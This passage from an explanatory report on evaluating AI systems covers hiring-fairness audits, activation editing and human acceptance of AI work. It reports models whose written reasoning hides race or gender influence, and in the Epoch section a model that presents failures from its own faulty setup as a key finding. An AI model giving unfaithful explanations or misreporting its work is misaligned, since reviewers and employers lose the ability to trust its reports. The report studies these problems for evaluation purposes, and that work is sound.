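Evaluators must also choose which groups to compare. Verheyden and colleagues point out that data scientists usually choose both the metric and the attribute that defines the groups. An audit that separately compares men with women and older with younger applicants can miss a problem that affects only older women. Their dashboard gives users some control over both choices. Users can combine attributes and set a weight for each of four fairness metrics, which immediately changes the overall fairness score. Two people with different priorities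 can therefore give the same system different scores without either making a mistake.

People who know the setting don't always understand the metrics. In the dashboard study, most of the 70 human resources employees and job seekers correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. But the participants' median score on a test of how the fairness scores worked was only 43% after using the tool, up from 40% before. Human resources employees and job seekers performed about equally well. They could judge what matters in hiring, but many would need help turning those judgments into a formula.

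### What abstraction leaves out

Selbst and colleagues also argue more generally that fairness is a property of a social system, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a program is only one part of that system. Computer scientists often describe a program only by its inputs and outputs, so that they can ignore everything else and reuse the program elsewhere. Much of computing depends on this practice, which is called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues describe five errors, which they call traps, that tend to follow when developers forget that the program is part of a larger social system.

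The framing trap is leaving out part of the process that produces the outcome. Suppose a pretrial risk tool flags 30% of the defendants in each of two groups. If judges detain everyone flagged in one group, half of those flagged in the other, and no one else, the detention rates will be 30% and 15%. Comparing only the tool's flag rates would miss this difference.

Developers fall into the portability trap when they move a system to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. The same classification method can predict who will be a good employee and who will reoffend, but a fairness criterion that suits hiring may be wrong for a court. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there, in part because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a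 generator or pay for electricity.

The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. A formula based only on outcomes cannot be used to distinguish firing someone because of race, which is illegal, from firing the same person for a legitimate reason. Treating the four-fifths rule as a complete test of discrimination is another example. In law, a low ratio between groups' selection rates is only the first step, and even if the employer validates the test, the plaintiff can still propose a less discriminatory alternative. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes fairness research for using the legal term "disparate impact" without this context.

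The ripple effect trap is failing to anticipate how people will respond to the system. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants questions such as how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess what the question is for have a reason to lie, and if they do, a model that assumes honest answers will be wrong. A score for dangerousness can also lead judges to think more about keeping people locked up and less about rehabilitation, simply because nobody gives them a score for rehabilitation.

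The last error, the solutionism trap, is assuming that the answer must involve technology. A jurisdiction that wants fewer people in jail before trial could build a fair risk tool. It could also release defendants charged with nonviolent crimes by default, which might make the tool unnecessary.

This is a conceptual argument with illustrations, so it can't establish how often each error occurs or how much harm it does. Applying it fully may also be impractical, since no evaluator can model a whole court system. Selbst and colleagues accept this. They recommend that developers include at least one social element in the analysis, such as the judge's response to the score, and state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. This advice is practical, and an evaluator can test it. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they compared the doctors' enrollment decisions with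 the algorithm's scores.

### A hiring tool that looks fair on average

Knowledge of the setting also affects which decisions an evaluator should group together, as New York City's rules for hiring software show. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which lets employers use certain automated hiring or promotion tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

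The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculation for a bias audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes the same ratio as under the four-fifths rule for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's rule sets no minimum ratio, so "passing" generally means having ratios above four-fifths. *Null Compliance* (2024) objects to the term "bias audit" because the law covers only disparate impact by race and gender.

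In the rule's example, a vendor pools applicant data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a Stanford-led study by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), suggests that such pooling can hide a lot. The study uses data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

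Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average it recommended 58% of applicants, and the researchers believe that employers were very likely to reject the rest.

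Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the positions, as earlier research from pymetrics had done, and found that no group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the white rate. Then they tested each position separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's rate fell below the four-fifths threshold and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

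| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
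| Extra recommendations if selected there at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Even sorting positions by type of occupation revealed the problem only in architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Bana, interviewed in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), explains the effect with a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs, so the averages look balanced. She says this is roughly the pattern in the data. However, dilution may explain more of the effect, since the study found adverse impact against white applicants in only 0.5% of positions. If nine equally large jobs have a ratio of 0.95 and a tenth has a ratio of 0.65, the pooled ratio is 0.92, which hides the tenth job's low ratio even though no other job favors the disadvantaged group.

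A program can compute the ratio for each position as easily as the pooled ratio. The human contribution was recognizing that people apply for particular jobs and that US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. An auditor who knew only that the four-fifths rule compares selection rates could have followed the city's example and missed the problem.

The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them. Ten coin flips, by comparison, all come up tails about 0.1% of the time. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose, so the researchers simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had made independent decisions. An employer that checks only its own selection rates can't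 see this effect.

These findings have important limits. They come from a single vendor that used games rather than résumés, and only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they couldn't determine whether any position's selection procedure was justified or illegal. The data also end in 2022. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* that companies are now building hiring tools with language models and agents, which may have different patterns of bias.

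New York could fix this by requiring ratios for each position, but enforcement is also a problem. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit under the law up to early November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective," citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

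### Can developers write the context down?

Supporters of automated evaluation reasonably reply that people who know something important about the setting can write it into a rubric or choose a better target, and software can then apply either to every case. A recruiter who notices that the résumé screener penalizes unusual job titles can add a criterion about them, and a machine judge can check it on thousands of summaries. An auditor can add a breakdown by position to a script and run it every month.

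The health-care study supports this reply. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. When a model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. The better target didn't reduce accuracy much. The highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending under the chronic-conditions model, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

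The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. Before the change, black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced a group that was 29.2% black, compared with 19.2% under the doctors' decisions. Once someone had identified the right goal, software could apply it more consistently than doctors working case by case.

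But this reply still requires someone to supply the knowledge first. Obermeyer and colleagues say producing new labels takes a deep understanding of the field. Software can help with part of this work. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method that compares possible targets using a small sample. With data on 1,024 patients, AEquity could identify which of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions was least biased. However, those three candidates came from the earlier study, and the method would have been much less useful to a developer who had only thought of cost.

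Writing the context down also doesn't settle who decides what it includes. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit can legitimize an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the objective. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives the institution considered and what would happen without automation. They also want affected communities to influence the objective before the system is deployed. A machine judge could perfectly apply a vendor's detailed rubric even if the vendor had taken none of these steps.

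Even "medical need" leaves a difficult choice open. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care, but some very sick patients may benefit much less than moderately sick ones. Researchers could estimate those benefits with the right data, but the hospital would still have to decide whether the extra care should go to the sickest patient or to the one it would help most.

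## The case for examining how a model reaches its answers

A company can choose a sensible goal, compare the right groups and read the outputs carefully, and still approve a résumé screener that makes decisions for bad reasons, because the tests happened not to expose them. Interpretability researchers therefore want evaluators to find out what a model's decisions depend on, examining its internals where they can.

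In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this idea on hiring. When they added ordinary details to the prompt, models that had looked fair showed bias, but the researchers found no trace of it in the models' written reasoning. They then removed most of the bias by editing the models' internal activations.

### Adding realistic detail to a fairness test

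Karvonen and Marks ran paired audits on eight language models, four commercial and four open. They took 111 résumés of IT workers and made copies that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, which signaled race and gender. Each prompt told the model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate.

Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest is a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warns of legal trouble and forbids discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups. A third tells the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest covers the principles of fair hiring in several paragraphs. These instructions worked in simple prompts with no details about the employer, where interview rates for black and white candidates differed by about two percentage points or less.

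The researchers then made the prompts more like a real hiring brief. They added the name of a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir), the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also had a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. With the same instructions against bias, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and gaps for individual combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15 points.

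Wherever a gap appeared, it favored black over white candidates and women over men. The diversity language on Meta's page does not seem to explain this, because the gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted that language. People disagree about whether employers should give such preferences, but two of the four instructions explicitly forbade them, so a gap under either one means the model failed to do what the employer asked.

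Gaps of this size could matter legally. Mistral accepted about 40% of candidates on average in the realistic setting. An 11-point gap around that average would mean accepting roughly 45% of one group and 34% of the other, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Gemma-2 27B accepted about 80%, and at that rate the same gap would give a ratio of 0.87, which is above the threshold.

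It was hard to predict which details would cause bias. When the three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap with Meta's text disappeared. Adding the top-10% rule brought it back. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no disparity in the open models it audited on short prompts with clear cues, and sensibly describes this result as "a statement about a task, not about the models."

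None of this required looking inside a model. Anyone who can submit résumés can run a paired audit with realistic prompts, and evaluators should. But it is difficult to cover the range of realistic prompts. Three companies, four instructions, two answer formats and an optional selectivity rule already make 48 prompts, and the experiment still left out the detailed job description that a real screener would normally have.

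### Why stated reasoning can mislead a reviewer

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can omit a factor that influenced the answer. Karvonen and Marks checked this reasoning in settings where models showed clear bias, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no case where it mentioned race or gender as a factor. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it favored black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision flipped with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

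One of these résumés described about twenty years of IT work in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, and the reason given was that the candidate's skills were transferable despite the government focus. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected him, and the reasons given were an outdated résumé format, a mostly government background and a lack of modern technology experience. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

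Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. Doubts that stated reasoning is faithful go back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, summarized in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. The researchers showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). This made the models favor (A) on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for it even when it was wrong. Such biasing features cut accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports similar behavior on ordinary questions with no planted bias. When researchers asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times.

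*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer first and then generate a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or it may carry information in word choices that look innocent to a reader. Résumé screening is especially open to after-the-fact justification, because a model can easily produce a respectable reason to accept or reject almost anyone. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on harder problems, where the model needs the written steps to reach an answer.

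Measurements of faithfulness vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that used a hint revealed this in only 1% to 20% of cases, and another in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. In the second study, training method predicted faithfulness better than size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was usually below 0.6.

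The evidence from the newest models is mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. No leading developer reports a set of tests that covers all three failures.

An evaluator can at least detect when a model's stated reasoning omits something that affected its decision, without looking inside the model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated method for this and applied it to seven models, using the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks. A language model reads a few of the inputs and proposes attributes that might affect decisions. The method then creates pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute and counts how often the decision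 flips. It reports a hidden bias if the flips lean significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

In hiring, the method found unmentioned gender bias in five of the seven models and unmentioned racial bias in five. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points and again favored women and candidates with black-sounding names. The models generally didn't mention these attributes, but for one concept related to race, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. When a model mentions an attribute, a reviewer can question its role in the decision, though the mention doesn't make the decision fair.

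There is also good evidence that models' explanations carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two features. A second model saw the first model's answer for one patient and had to predict its answer for the other, both with and without the explanation. The researchers then computed

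gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, which suggests that a model has some access to its own criteria. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at naming an edit to the input that changes their answer, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models.

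However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictor models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men unless it swerved and killed four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations can therefore be useful on average but still mislead fairness reviewers about the attributes they care about, such as sex.

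### Editing a concept inside the model

Since neither the instructions nor the stated reasoning was reliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes for each piece of text at each layer. Earlier research had found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. If race corresponds to such a direction, an activation's position along it indicates how strongly the text signals one race or the other. Their method, affine concept editing, moves every activation to a neutral position along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

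The first step is to find the average activations, m₁ and m₂, for two groups of people. The researchers computed these by running each model on an existing set of synthetic decision scenarios in which the people differ by race or gender.

The difference between the averages gives the direction:

u = (m₁ − m₂) / σ, rescaled to have length 1.

Here σ is the standard deviation of each number in the activation. Dividing by it keeps numbers that always vary a lot from dominating the result.

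Next comes the neutral target, which is the midpoint between the two groups along u:

b = ½ (m₁ · u + m₂ · u).

The dot product m₁ · u measures how far m₁ lies along the direction.

Finally, while the model reads a résumé, a program shifts each activation v so that it lands on the target:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with m₁ = (5, 6), m₂ = (2, 2) and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The difference is (3, 4), so u = (0.6, 0.8). Along u, m₁ lies at 7.8 and m₂ at 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. A new résumé with the activation (6, 4) lies at 6.8, which is 1.5 too far toward the first group. Subtracting 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (5.1, 2.8), which lies at 5.3. The part of the activation at right angles to u stays the same.

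The program makes this shift for race and gender together, for every piece of text and at every layer. The shift doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can switch it on or off. The midpoint matters because the simpler method of setting the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to the four open models. It typically reduced bias to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5, including in the realistic settings where instructions had failed. They also measured how much the edit reduced general ability, using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and how it changed the share of candidates accepted.

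| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in acceptance rate, simple prompts | Change in acceptance rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −1.4 points | −6.8 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | +1.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −0.7 points | +13.5 points |

The edit did negligible harm to Mistral and Gemma-2 but noticeable harm to the smaller Gemma-3 model. The change in acceptance rates is a bigger concern. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic setting mainly to correcting bias, but this probably can't explain the whole increase for Gemma-3 12B. Suppose its gaps by race and gender were each 12 points, the largest average gap they report. The overall acceptance rate would be about 12 points below the rate for black women, the most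 favored group. Raising everyone to that rate would add about 12 points, but the edit added 13.5. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient as well as fairer, so a company with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust its cutoff.

### Using an edit to find the cause

Editing can also help an evaluator work out why a model treats two résumés differently. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. Each pair has one college in Washington and one in Atlanta, and the researchers considered all four broadly comparable in academic standing.

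The models favored candidates from the historically black colleges, which could reflect inferred race or other differences between the colleges, such as prestige or academic focus. When the researchers removed the race direction from the models, the gap shrank to a small fraction of its size. They had derived that direction from separate synthetic data in which names or explicit statements signaled race, so removing it should have made little difference if the models had been responding only to prestige.

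This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the models were inferring race. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also carry information about education and income, so a direction learned from names may capture some of that too. The evidence would be stronger if removing an unrelated direction left the college gap intact.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an anonymized résumé can still reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with particular groups. Language models identified ethnicity and gender from these details alone, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. Removing the details lowered Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score from 0.97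 to 0.13, and the listed languages accounted for nearly all of the difference.

Another option is to change how a concept is represented inside the model and see how the output changes. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) first shift an activation to a neutral point, then push it toward one group or the other in small steps. The slope of the model's output against the size of the push measures how much its decision depends on the concept. On a credit-scoring task, changing the stated gender altered Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of bad credit by less than 1 point, while the internal test gave a sensitivity of about 5. On a mock trial task, Saul-7B, a legal model, convicted speakers of African American English about 3 points more often than speakers of mainstream English, while the internal test gave a sensitivity of 20.

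These larger numbers measure how the model's output would respond if its internal signal for race or gender changed, not how differently it treats actual people, so they are better as a reason to investigate than as proof of discrimination. They also depend on the data used to find the direction. Saul-7B's sensitivity fell from 20 to 5 with a race direction from a different dataset. The ordinary audit was even less stable, though. When the prompt stated the speaker's race instead of implying it through dialect, the 3-point gap against black speakers became a 15-point gap in their favor. Both internal tests found bias against the same group. On admissions and medical tasks, where ordinary audits found little bias, the internal test generally found little too.

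An edit that removes a gap may not have removed the concept. In tests on Llama-2 7B, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used several simpler methods to switch the gender in a model's activations. Newly trained classifiers could still recover the original gender 89% to 99% of the time. These methods were designed to replace one gender with the other, so the result doesn't directly apply to edits that move gender to a midpoint. It is still a good reason to keep running paired audits after an edit.

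### Newer models and limited access

Karvonen and Marks tested models that were current in mid-2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a test of their realistic prompts or their edit on models released in 2026. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) comes closest. It audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each of which judged about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded black or white. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favored white candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one that favored black candidates by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

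This is encouraging, but the prompts were simple. They gave the firm, job title and location, asked for a one-word answer, and included no culture text or selectivity rule. The 2025 models also looked nearly fair on simple prompts, so the new results can't show whether realistic details would still bring out a larger gap.

The direction of bias isn't fixed either. In the Singapore study, the added details favored Chinese and Caucasian men. Keita and colleagues had five older models estimate salaries for matched résumés whose male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" or "empathetic." The average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men in every test. A model could therefore favor women for interviews and men for pay. An advantage of editing toward a midpoint is that the developer doesn't need to know in advance which group the model favors.

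The developer needs to know which attribute to remove. Karvonen and Marks used one direction for race (black and white) and another for gender (male and female), and did not test age, disability or other ethnic groups. Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a 2025 model, preferred applicants who spoke Spanish for a software job whose description didn't mention spoken languages, a preference few developers would have thought to look for. Testing a model's outputs can find such attributes, which a developer could then examine or edit inside the model.

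Editing also requires white-box access, which is why Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models. A company that buys a screener built on a commercial model would have to ask the model's developer to make the edit. Even with full access, no one can yet reliably predict bias from a model's internals. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks saw signs that models with more active race and gender features in simple tests became more biased in realistic ones. They had too few models to be confident, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

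## Whether automated scores match what experts and users accept

An automated score is only helpful to a company buying an AI system if it predicts whether people can use the system's output. Several studies from 2026 tested this by having people judge the same kinds of work that programs and machine judges score. The automated scores were often accurate enough to distinguish a much better system from a worse one, but they were poor estimates of how much of the work people would accept.

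### Code that passes its tests

Programming should suit automated scoring because a program can run the code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, tests AI agents on 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's change passes a set of tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it.

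In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, published a comparison of these two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Nobody told them who or what had written each change.

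The four maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, though a perfectly consistent group would have accepted them all. To account for rejections that have nothing to do with AI, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. In its example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%, because maintainers accepted its changes half as often as the human ones.

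After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would accept its changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is sensible, but 47 changes is a small sample. A 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A baseline of 54% would shrink the gap to about 15 points, and a baseline of 80% would widen it to about 29. So there is very probably a gap, but its size is uncertain.

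The tests rarely rejected valid changes. Maintainers mostly reviewed changes that had passed, and METR counted the rest as rejected. To check this assumption, METR also had them review 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one issue. Acceptable changes therefore nearly always pass the tests, but passing is far from enough for a change to be accepted.

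Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or didn't fix the issue even though they passed every test. The mix of reasons differed between models, which a developer choosing between them would want to know but the benchmark score doesn't show. Claude 4 Opus passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

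METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. The models' scores were still roughly half of what the automated grader gave them, so the maintainers' objections were not only about finishing touches.

METR says this is not a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial. Maintainers may have recognized human changes that their project had already merged, which would exaggerate the gap, but they were also told to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

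It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from 2025, suggests that acceptance can be too strict a measure of usefulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the human-written tests, but none of these four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems.

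However, METR estimated that a person could fix those four in 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. These estimates are very rough and leave out the time a person spends finding the problems. Still, a team that expects to edit an agent's work should probably measure repair time as well as acceptance, because a change that no maintainer would merge could still save time.

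### Research work graded by hand

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own work, starting with three tasks. It graded each result by asking whether the employee who normally did the task would use it. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article and revised it twice in response to about forty comments. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and the employee preferred to start from scratch. This is only one article and one fairly old model, but it shows that revising doesn't always make work acceptable.

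Epoch has since expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

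In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people graded the models' work against a rubric of what Epoch expects from its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

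Some of the faults would be hard for a simple automated check to catch. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could confirm that the experiment had run and that the report contained a numerical finding, but a grader had to notice that the finding came from a mistake in the setup.

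Another fault was a matter of taste. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from, but its chart had too much information to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The graders found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to doubt their reliability as judges of this kind of work.

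The 17-point difference is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time. In October, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two models tied on Epoch's tasks.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 11 tasks and each model had one attempt. If the tasks count equally, moving from complete failure to complete success on one task would raise a model's average by nine points. Epoch also graded by its own standards, and another employer might care less about charts. But the comparison shows that two models can look equally good on benchmarks and differ a lot in how well they do the work one employer needs.

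Epoch's standard is also attainable. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar test to a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed it from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, in fields including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the median project took 11.5 hours of professional work, for which the client paid $200.

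Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work meets the client's brief at least as well as what the paid professional delivered, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That was still the highest rate on the latest available leaderboard, from late July 2026, which doesn't cover Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models. The 95% interval for the 15.8% rate is about 12% to 21%, accounting for sampling error alone.

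Part of the increase came from a better setup. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could usually spend $150. A second AI agent also criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and Fable 5 revised until the critic accepted the draft or the money ran out. This is closer to how people work than a single attempt, and the Center for AI Safety found that it improved the results.

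Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The evaluators may well be reliable, though kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be better evidence.

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to replace it as the judge. The agent inspected both the AI's files and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate. Then they used the agent on two newer models.

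| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the machine judge |
|---|---|---|
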